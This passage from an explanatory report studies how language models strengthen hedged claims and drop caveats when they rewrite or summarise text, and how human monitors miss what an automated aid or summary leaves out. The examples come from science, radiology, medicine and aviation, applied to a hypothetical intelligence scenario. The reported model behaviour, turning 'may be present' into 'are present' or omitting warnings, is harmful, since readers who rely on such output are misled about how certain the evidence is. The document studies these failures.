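| Model | Average | Science, news | Science, paraphrase | X-ray, simpler | X-ray, paraphrase | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0 | 44.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
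| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 57.7 | 43.1 | 18.2 | 31.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 20.1 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 26.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Llama changed certainty most often but had no upward bias, and with the X-ray sentences it lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

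One source said that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase said that it "is". A model can also make a claim sound more certain without removing a hedge. When a source said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors could help wounds regrow tissue, Claude's news version began "Scientists have discovered".

Shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain than the original, which is a concern for a 60-word summary. But shortening wasn't the whole cause, because several models also raised the certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

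Most of the changes behind the 75 percent figure were slight. When the researchers counted only pairs in which the judge found one text "clearly" more certain, distortion in news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

The judge also produces false positives. In a trial, an earlier version reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, nine of them toward greater certainty. Some of those pairs may really have differed, since three of the researchers agreed only weakly when they rated such pairs. Still, a rate like GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5 percent could be mostly noise. A second, older method found lower rates overall, including 25 to 36 percent for scientific paraphrases.

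Nobody knows why most models tend to strengthen claims. Belem and colleagues tested whether models do this to claims they already treat as true, but found no meaningful link. Models may have picked up the confident style of science news from their training text. Training on human ratings could also contribute, since earlier research found raters tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty. Neither explanation accounts for Llama's results.

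### Repeated rewriting

An intelligence judgment may be rewritten several times before it reaches a briefing slide. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, then compared each with the original.

Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first version, but certainty in the X-ray sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku had raised certainty in 20 percent of the X-ray examples after one rewrite and in 40 percent after five, while the share with lower certainty stayed roughly flat. One sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to "may be present" and finally to "are present". A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might have approved every step.

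If each rewrite had an independent 20 percent chance of strengthening a sentence, and no sentence weakened again, 67 percent of sentences (1 − 0.8⁵) would be stronger after five rewrites. The actual figure of 40 percent suggests that some sentences are much less likely to be strengthened than others. Analysts would benefit from knowing which wordings last, but the study doesn't identify them.

The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove. Intelligence reports hedge most of their judgments, and models may therefore treat them more like the X-ray sentences, although the researchers caution that hedging may not have caused the difference.

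### Prompts and settings

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks: keep the meaning, don't hallucinate and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the instructions reduced average distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the upward bias, so that rises and falls in certainty were about equally common.

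About 40 percent of the outputs still changed the level of certainty, but an agency that checked only the average would see success, because hedges that were too strong offset hedges that were too weak. That offsetting doesn't help a commander who reads only one summary.

Chatbots normally pick each word with some randomness. With greedy decoding, a model always takes the likeliest next word, which makes its answers more repeatable. When the researchers switched the models to greedy decoding, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, mostly because more outputs became more certain. An agency might well choose this setting for consistency and lose more of the hedges in its reports.

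### Larger models and longer texts

Four of the five models in the main test are small or inexpensive versions. Belem and colleagues therefore ran larger relatives of three of them on two of the tasks:

| Model | News, changed | X-ray paraphrase, changed | News, raised | X-ray paraphrase, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 25.8% | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% | 16.2% |
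| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 29.1% | 49.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 24.3% | 48.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% | 49.9% | 15.5% |

Larger Claude models did better with news, but size made little difference when they paraphrased X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings about twice as often as it raised it, but raised it in most of the X-ray sentences it changed. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the model and the material, so an agency would have to test them together. All of these models predate the leading ones of autumn 2026.

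A model rewriting one sentence also doesn't have to choose what to keep, as it does when summarising a report. In a further test, the five original models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and summarised each in a sentence. They changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims they kept, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In whole findings sections from X-ray reports, they changed only 2 to 5 percent. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they haven't validated the method for longer texts against human judgments. Even so, the models' strong tendency to increase certainty in the abstracts is a worrying sign for summaries.

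Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found much higher rates of this in longer medical records. They collected 1,200 clinical documents averaging 572 words and containing 9,184 marked expressions of certainty, such as "possible pneumonia". Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty didn't fully prevent this.

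Du and colleagues deliberately favoured documents with many kinds of uncertainty, and a software tool marked the expressions of uncertainty with about 82 percent accuracy, so the rates may not apply to ordinary records. But the doctors, like intelligence analysts, used different words for different degrees of doubt. The models had trouble telling neighbouring levels apart, even when asked directly. "Likely" and "very likely" are neighbours on the ICD 203 scale, and confusing them could turn a 60 percent chance into a 90 percent one.

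### Hedges in speech

Some hedges disappear because a summary replaces spoken language with formal prose. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small model, Qwen2, to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, 64 of which they had labelled as misleading. Conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "I wonder" fell from about 46 to 9 per 1,000 words. Formal hedges such as "probably" became more common, but not by enough to make up for the loss.

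Words that express certainty also became rarer in the summaries, along with emotional and personal language, while technical and institutional terms took up a larger share of the text. The researchers think these changes made the speakers seem more coherent and authoritative than they had in the videos.

Another model then tried to spot the misleading videos. It missed 1 of the 64 when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries. With summaries, it also wrongly flagged fewer of the ten sound videos, two instead of six. The summaries seem to have made both kinds of video more believable, though the study can't show how much of that was due to the lost hedges. One researcher assigned all the labels, and a better summariser might do less harm.

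In intelligence work, a hedge is probably most likely to be lost before analysts write the report. If the dock worker said "I think they were launchers, or something like that", a summary of his interview might reduce it to "the source identified launchers". The analysts would then have no reason to add a caveat. A finished report already uses formal hedges, which survived better in these summaries.

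### Are journalists any better?

Human writers change certainty too, but it is hard to say how often. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people with relevant degrees rate the certainty of 800 scientific findings and of the versions in news articles and tweets. The certainty differed in 60 percent of the pairs. The news article or tweet was more certain than the original finding in about 33 percent, leaving about 27 percent where it was less certain. Most of the models tended more strongly to increase certainty.

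Belem and colleagues ran their own judge on human-written news from the same collection of findings, and it flagged a change in only 23.9 percent. The gap between 60 and 23.9 percent is probably due in large part to method. Wührl and colleagues had people rate each text separately, and those people often disagreed, so some pairs would seem to differ by chance. The judge compared the two texts directly and could rate them as equal.

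The 23.9 percent is fairer to compare with the 44 to 75 percent for the models' news rewrites, because the same judge produced both figures. The comparison suggests that the models changed certainty two to three times as often as journalists. But nobody has yet given both the same task. The journalists were writing whole articles, with their own interviews and editors, while the models rewrote one sentence with no context.

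Journalists may even be more cautious than scientists. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with their descriptions in the news, and the news versions sounded less certain on average. They also found that the number of hedges in a sentence only moderately predicted how certain it seemed to readers. "Further research is necessary" expresses plenty of doubt without a hedge word, so a program that only counted words like "probably" would miss that doubt.

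That caution doesn't extend to every part of a paper. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) compared news reports with full papers and found that journalists tended to play down findings from the abstract but overstate those from the limitations section. This may be because scientists write more tentatively there, leaving more room for exaggeration. If staff officers have the same habit, they might handle page 1 of the launcher report carefully but turn "the infrared images suggest decoys" on page 31 into "the launchers are decoys". The commander would then be too sure that flights into Tarn were safe.

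## What human monitors do when an alarm fails to sound

Dropped caveats and hedges would do less harm if readers noticed they were missing. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly in aviation, on how well people notice problems that a monitoring aid fails to report. A missed alarm is a different fault from an omission in a summary.

### Whose error it is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking. It can cause errors when the machine is silent and when it gives a wrong prompt.

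Suppose a technician at Tarn airfield monitors a fuel line using a wall gauge and a program that beeps if the pressure drops. One night the pressure drops and the program doesn't beep. This is a missed alarm, which is the program's error. If the technician checks the gauge anyway and closes the valve, no harm follows. If she doesn't check it because she is waiting for a beep, she makes an operator omission error. If the program beeps on another night while the pressure is normal, and she closes the valve without checking the gauge, she makes a commission error.

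When an alarm fails to sound, the operator may still notice the event or may overlook it, which is an omission error. Experimenters can decide in advance how many events an aid will fail to flag, then count how many of those people overlook.

### Eighty students and a faulty aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment of this kind in 1999. Skitka gives the full account in *Automation*, a report to NASA, which supported the research.

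Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to watch a map and gauges, and press the right button when their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away too long lost the chance to respond. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

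Half the students had a monitoring aid that displayed messages about events and what to do. The other half had only the gauges and map. The experimenters had programmed the aid to stay silent on six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others. They warned the students that the aid could fail in either way, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The scoring was generous, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing. The unaided students' low average shows that the events were easy to spot for someone who was watching. Subtracting that average, as an estimate of what the aided students would have missed anyway, leaves 2.26, so the six missed alarms caused about two operator omission errors per aided student.

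The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students who used it guessed 81 percent on average. Since they underestimated the aid, too high an opinion of it doesn't explain why they depended on it.

The students' answers to a questionnaire offer a better clue. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to miss fewer (−0.35), although Skitka's text states this relationship backwards. The students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

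### What the aid gained and lost

Despite these errors, the aided students did better overall. The table divides the 100 events by what the aid did. The unaided students' score on the last six events is their total minus their other scores.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
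| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

At one point, the report wrongly says that aided students caught 65 percent of the unannounced events. They caught 3.56 of six, or 59 percent, and only 59 percent fits the total.

A correct message raised the average score on an event by 0.13, and a missed alarm lowered it by 0.38, so one missed alarm cancelled the benefit of about three correct messages. At those rates, an aid that never gave a wrong instruction could miss a quarter of all events before students would do better without it. This calculation assumes that students would keep relying on the aid as much as before, but later experiments suggest that they wouldn't. It also treats every event as equally important, although in a real cockpit noticing an engine fire matters far more than making a radio call on time.

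Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. That is a reasonable reaction to the events the aid failed to announce, but removing the aid would have lowered the students' total score.

Wrong instructions caused even more errors than missing alarms. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one followed none, although checking the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

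### A second person, a lesson and a reminder

Airliners have two pilots, so an obvious remedy is to have a second person monitor too. Skitka tested this with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

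The experimenters also varied the training. They told some crews they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others they had to. A third of the crews learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges when the aid was silent. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. Neither the second person, the training nor the reminder made a significant difference. If two people had watched independently and each had missed 31 percent, both would have missed only about 10 percent of the events, or 0.57 of the six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement that big, but not necessarily a small one.

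The co-pilot's arithmetic may have taken up too much attention. Another possibility is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The crew study can't show which explanation is right.

The lesson about errors did reduce commission errors. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who were ordered to check and 3.84 for those who only knew that they could. It is harder to explain why the lesson didn't reduce omission errors, which it covered explicitly. Perhaps people remember the lesson when an instruction appears on the screen, but have no such prompt when the aid displays nothing. The "Verify" reminder had the same weakness, because it was designed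 to appear only when the aid displayed something.

### Professional pilots

Students who fly a desktop simulator for course credit have little reason to be careful, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). These pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, also made errors.

The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they went back through the results. It doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful, because careful pilots may feel more accountable.

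When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to remember cues that they would have expected to see but that hadn't been there. For example, a pilot who expects the temperature to rise with every engine fire might recall a rise that never happened. Operators who are asked whether they checked an instrument may therefore give an honest but wrong answer, so a record of where they looked or what they opened is better evidence.

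### Where the attention goes

In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain these errors largely in terms of attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and tends to withdraw attention from whatever the machine is supposed to monitor. They found that this complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as beginners, and doesn't go away with simple practice.

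The account fits the student experiment well in one respect, since the joystick task demanded constant attention. But if the aid had freed attention for the joystick, aided students should have followed the target more closely than unaided students, and they didn't. They also found the session just as difficult. So either they shifted their attention from the gauges to something the experimenters didn't measure, or they were less attentive overall.

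Commission errors seem to have a similar cause. In another of Skitka's studies, 70 students imagined an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and usually believed the more reliable one. On average, they did not favor the computer. If people don't favor the computer when they see both sources, students in the flight experiments probably followed the wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges.

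Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe more direct evidence. In a simulated spacecraft, an aid diagnosed faults in the life-support system, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. Each reading stayed hidden until someone clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones people had checked. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants accepted it in one earlier study and 75 percent in another. Most of those who accepted it hadn't opened all the readings they needed, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

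Looking at the contradictory reading isn't always enough. Manzey and colleagues also concluded that some people see it and decide to believe the aid, while others look straight at it without taking it in, an effect the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing".

### Trusting silence and obeying alarms

Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University divided dependence on an alarm into reliance, the assumption that all is well while the alarm is silent, and compliance, the readiness to act when it sounds. In theory, missed alarms reduce reliance and false alarms reduce compliance. An operator who misses a problem because the alarm stayed silent has made an omission error, which is a failure of reliance.

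In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to observe the two separately. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for camouflaged targets and monitored gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm missed three failures and sounded falsely once, while the fourth group's missed one failure and sounded falsely three times. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which error to expect more often.

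| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly misses | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 61% | 75% |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 16 seconds |

The delay runs from the alarm or, for pilots without one, from the failure itself.

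Pilots with a perfect alarm sensibly spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as pilots with no alarm. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures looked at the gauges more than those with no alarm, so their reliance on it had fallen. Their compliance had not fallen, because they still turned to the gauges within four seconds when the alarm sounded.

The extra vigilance didn't improve detection. Every group caught all the failures in quiet periods, but when the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the miss-prone alarm caught only 58 percent, far fewer than those without an alarm. They also seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, although the differences between groups in that task were only marginally significant. Each pilot faced ten failures, so these percentages are rough.

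### When people stop trusting silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a stronger test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, giving 32 students many more chances to see an alarm fail. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, keeping a drifting ball on target while checking whether a gauge was within a permitted range. The gauge went out of range in 40 of the trials. One group's alarm sounded in only eight of those 40 and never sounded falsely. Another group's alarm sounded in all 40, but also in 32 of the 40 trials in which the gauge stayed within range.

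How much trust a silent alarm deserves depends on

share of silences that are correct = silent trials without a failure ÷ all silent trials

For the miss-prone alarm, this is 40 ÷ (40 + 32), or 56 percent, so silence was hardly more informative than a coin toss. For the alarm with many false alarms, it is 8 ÷ 8, or 100 percent.

Students with the miss-prone alarm adapted well. They overlooked only 5 percent of the failures it missed, and when it did sound, they responded as fast as students with a perfect alarm. But watching the gauge made their tracking worse. Their average tracking error was 182, while the groups with a perfect alarm or none averaged between 98 and 131. They also reported a failure in 18 percent of the silent trials in which nothing was wrong, compared with about 7 percent for students with the perfect alarm.

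In Dixon's experiment the aid missed 32 events, and students overlooked 5 percent of them, or 1.6. In Skitka's first experiment the aid missed only six events, and students overlooked an average of 2.44. Dixon's less reliable aid thus left fewer events unnoticed, apparently because its users had stopped trusting it. The comparison is loose, since Dixon's students had at least 18 seconds to spot each failure, knew which kind of error to expect and saw the screen flash red after every wrong answer. Still, it fits the finding that people check more once they have seen an aid fail.

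It also suggests that alarms for rare events are especially risky. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in one hour out of every 100, and an aid misses half of these events but never gives a false alarm. In 10,000 hours there will be 100 events, and the aid will announce 50 of them. It will be silent for the other 9,950 hours, and in 9,900 of those nothing will be wrong. An operator who checks the gauges during every silent hour will find nothing about 199 times out of 200, and could easily conclude that checking is a waste of effort, even though the aid misses half of the dangerous events.

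### How false alarms affect trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms change how people respond to silence, so reliance and compliance aren't fully separate. The alarm never missed a failure, so the students who had many false alarms could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was quiet. But their tracking error rose to 243, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. False alarms are hard to overlook and may damage trust in the whole device.

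Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same imbalance with aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Students relied on green cues that were right 90 percent of the time when red cues were right 95 percent of the time, but not when red cues were right only 75 percent of the time. Changing the accuracy of the green cues between 75 and 95 percent did not significantly affect how readily students obeyed the red ones.

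These students also trusted the aid too little. In every group, they would have done better by following the cues and ignoring the pictures. The opposite happened in the flight experiments, and there are at least two possible reasons for the difference. A green cue is a visible message that someone can doubt, whereas silence is easy to overlook. The students also had only one task, so nothing competed for their attention.

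### Newer research

Experiments on modern AI tools have produced mixed evidence of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the positive results came from online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. This is a good reason not to apply the students' error rates to intelligence officers, although the results from professional pilots show that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

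The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Earlier results conflict on whether time pressure increases the bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI.

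Most of this newer work concerns commission errors. The safety report's evidence that people overlook what a system fails to flag comes from older automation without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common way to measure automation bias by counting how often people abandon a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. This measure can't detect errors people make when the system gives no advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, also measured only whether participants followed incorrect advice from an AI system. Participants could make corrections only after seeing the advice, so the study couldn't test for omission errors. Such a test needs an event that the system doesn't mention and another way for participants to discover it, such as the row of gauges in Skitka's experiment.

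## How an omission in a summary differs from a missed alarm

When the program at Tarn airfield fails to beep, the technician assumes that the fuel pressure is normal. When a summary doesn't mention decoys, the commander assumes that the launchers are real. In both cases a machine fails and a person then fails to make up for it. Checking a summary is a very different task from checking a gauge, though, so the results of the monitoring experiments don't apply directly to summaries. Skitka's students overlooked about 41 percent of the events that their aid failed to announce, but commanders wouldn't necessarily overlook the same share of omitted caveats.

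### What the two failures share

An alarm is usually silent because nothing is wrong, just as a summary usually leaves out a page because the reader doesn't need it. People who check either one mostly find no problem, so they tend to check less.

Summaries could still improve average results, which also improved for Skitka's students. A commander who has time to read one long report a day could read ten summaries instead, and would probably make better decisions that way than by reading one report and leaving nine unread. But if the launcher report was the one the commander would have read in full, a commander who read only its summary would miss the evidence of decoys. A study that measured only the average quality of decisions could show a benefit without detecting this loss.

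The rare failure can also do more harm than before, because people drop their other precautions. Suppose a staff officer used to read every report and tell the commander about anything surprising. If the unit reassigns that officer once it has summaries, nobody is left to catch an omission.

### The cost of checking

Skitka's students had the gauges in front of them, so they could check the aid at a glance. The commander has to read the 30,000-word report to check the launcher summary for omissions, which takes two hours at 250 words a minute. The commander asked for a summary to save that time.

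The commander could check each of the summary's seven claims by finding the passage that supports it. A missing fact could be on any page, so only someone who has read the whole report can say that nothing important is missing. Links from each sentence to its source page make the claims faster to check, but they don't lead to the pages left out of the summary.

A commander who never opens the report may therefore have made a reasonable choice about how to spend two hours, whereas failing to check in the monitoring experiments was largely a lapse of attention. Reminding the commander to be vigilant might do little, because reading the report would still take two hours.

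The reader of a summary is better off in one respect, because the full report remains available. The students' gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, and the students could no longer respond. The commander can open the launcher report an hour later, or have someone else read it before a decision that would be hard to reverse.

### Counting the failures

An engineer can write down in advance what the program at Tarn should announce, such as any drop in pressure below a set value. At the end of the year she can compare the program's log with the gauge's record and calculate

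miss rate = events the program failed to announce ÷ all events

The same calculation for a summary requires a list of the facts that mattered, and experts disagree about what belongs on it. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. Counting only those 71 halves the average number of omissions per summary from 5.6 to 2.8.

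Researchers can't fully avoid the problem by planting errors themselves. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of ways to grade radiology reports, researchers inserted errors they meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know the plan judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. That result concerns additions, and the radiologists might have graded omissions differently, but it shows that test designers can misjudge what matters to readers.

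The reviewers' instructions also affect the results. Fox and colleagues found something worth reporting in 27.8 to 96.5 percent of AI-written medical notes, depending on the standard.

Alarm designers also have to use judgment when they decide where a gauge's red zone begins. But they can decide once, before the alarm goes into service, and the same limit applies to every operator. An alarm's maker can therefore publish one miss rate for all customers, while a summary's omission rate applies only to the readers and decisions the testers had in mind.

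### When the failure comes to light

If the program misses a real drop in pressure, somebody will probably find fuel on the ground. The technician will then know that the program gave no alarm and will watch the gauge more closely, as Dixon's students did after seeing their alarm fail.

The commander may never get such a correction. Suppose the launchers are decoys and the commander reroutes the flights. No aircraft is hit, so the decision looks right, and nobody flies the old route to find out that it was also safe. Even if a later report reveals the decoys, the commander may blame the analysts for being fooled. Someone must compare the summary with the original report to learn that the analysts had warned of decoys, as the Senate Intelligence Committee did with the Iraq White Paper.

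There are exceptions. A backup system may hide a missed alarm for years, and an omission may come out the next morning when another officer mentions the dissent on page 52. But false statements in a summary are probably easier to discover than omissions. If the summary wrongly gave the number of launchers as twenty, an analyst who heard the commander repeat the figure would correct it at once. Users may therefore hear about a tool's false statements much more often than its omissions, and conclude that it rarely omits anything important.

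### Fluent text around a gap

An alarm that misses a threat stays silent, but a summary that omits a fact still contains other statements, most of them true. If the commander checks the range of the launchers and the rail link at Vell, both will be correct and the summary will seem more trustworthy, even though neither check covers page 31. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, explains that an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to verify.

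People are also poor at noticing that they lack information. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists this among the failings in judgment that psychologists have documented since the 1970s. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) applied findings from that research to intelligence work.

Hunter Gehlbach, Carly Robinson and Angus Fletcher tested the problem in *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024). According to ScienceBlog, 1,261 Americans took part online and read about a fictional school that was short of water. Some read only the arguments for merging it with a school that had enough water, while a control group received the full information. *Why Are We Convinced We Know What We Don’t?* reports that people who got half the information believed they had as much as the control group did. They felt just as competent to decide and expected most other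 people to agree with them.

Fletcher's explanation is that "people don't stop to think whether there might be more information". Readers of the 60-word launcher summary could easily do the same, because it gives a threat, a location and signs to watch for, which seem enough to decide about flights.

The experiment's participants had no particular reason to suspect that half the arguments were missing, whereas a commander who asks for 60 words from a 60-page report knows that the model has left out nearly everything. But the commander still doesn't know whether any of the missing pages would change the decision. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggest that people should assume some relevant information is missing. This is sensible advice, but it applies to every summary, so it can't help the commander choose which reports to open.

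Knowing what a report should contain may help more. The society's article notes that future research could test people who already know a fair amount about the topic. An officer who knows that US analysts normally state their confidence could notice that the launcher summary doesn't mention it, and ask, but would have no reason to expect infrared images from three particular nights.

### Do people notice omissions?

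In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues report the most relevant experiment. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out urgent warnings. One didn't address the signs of a possible blood clot, and the other responded to a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses.

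In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four of them. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each.

At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, but only 35 to 45 percent sent a faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. People who improve the wording of a summary may likewise feel that they have checked it.

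Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75 percent thought its drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful, because people tend to grow more complacent as a machine becomes more reliable. In ordinary use, errors might be much rarer than four in 18 drafts, which could make readers even less watchful.

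The physicians in this experiment noticed some omissions, which contradicts the claim that people can't see them. There was also no sign that omissions were harder to see than factual errors, but the experiment was small enough that a substantial difference could have gone undetected. It used only two drafts of each kind. Five of the 20 physicians caught the missing warning about ketoacidosis, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11 to 47 percent.

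The physicians could also use their training to supply the missing warning, which the commander can't do. Fox and colleagues class the physicians' review as one done without the source document, but the physicians did have the patient's message. A doctor who knows the signs of ketoacidosis can read that message and realise that advice about stomach viruses isn't enough. The commander couldn't work out from military training that the launchers at Vell were cold on three nights in March.

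### When readers have the source

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare model-written summaries with the original consultations or hospital records and highlight any important content missing from the summaries. In the 38 reviews they did without computer assistance, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

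The summarising model had made these omissions on its own, so the researchers needed a list of them to score the clinicians against. GPT-5 wrote the list, using summaries by human experts as a guide to what was important. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be disagreements with that list. In a separate check, two clinicians labelled every sentence in a sample of documents. Their agreement with GPT-5 about omissions was 0.80 for hospital records and 0.66 for consultations, where 1 is perfect agreement. These scores suggest that disagreement explains part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

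The length of the list may explain more. GPT-5 marked nearly half the sentences in the hospital records as important omissions, an average of about 56 per record, compared with about six per consultation. A clinician reviewing a hospital record could reasonably have stopped before highlighting that many.

Even so, the conditions favoured the clinicians. They knew they were looking for missing content, and the hospital records averaged only 115 sentences, whereas the launcher report has about 1,500 if its sentences average 20 words. Fox and colleagues treat the 50.4 percent as an optimistic upper bound.

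Readers catch errors more often when the text itself contains evidence of them. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on missing words that they could detect from the rest of the report. According to Fox and colleagues, the radiologists caught 61.8 percent on average, and individual rates ranged from 42 to 92 percent. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier experiment by Gertz and colleagues with 200 radiology reports, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of planted errors and less senior doctors caught 80.0 percent. But those errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right as well as omissions, so the figures don't show how many omissions the doctors found.

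| Study | What was missing or wrong | Share that readers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | Urgent warnings that a physician should know to give | About a quarter to a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | Important content from a source that the readers had | 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Words whose absence showed in the report itself | 61.8% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Omissions mixed with other planted errors | 80.0% to 89.3% |

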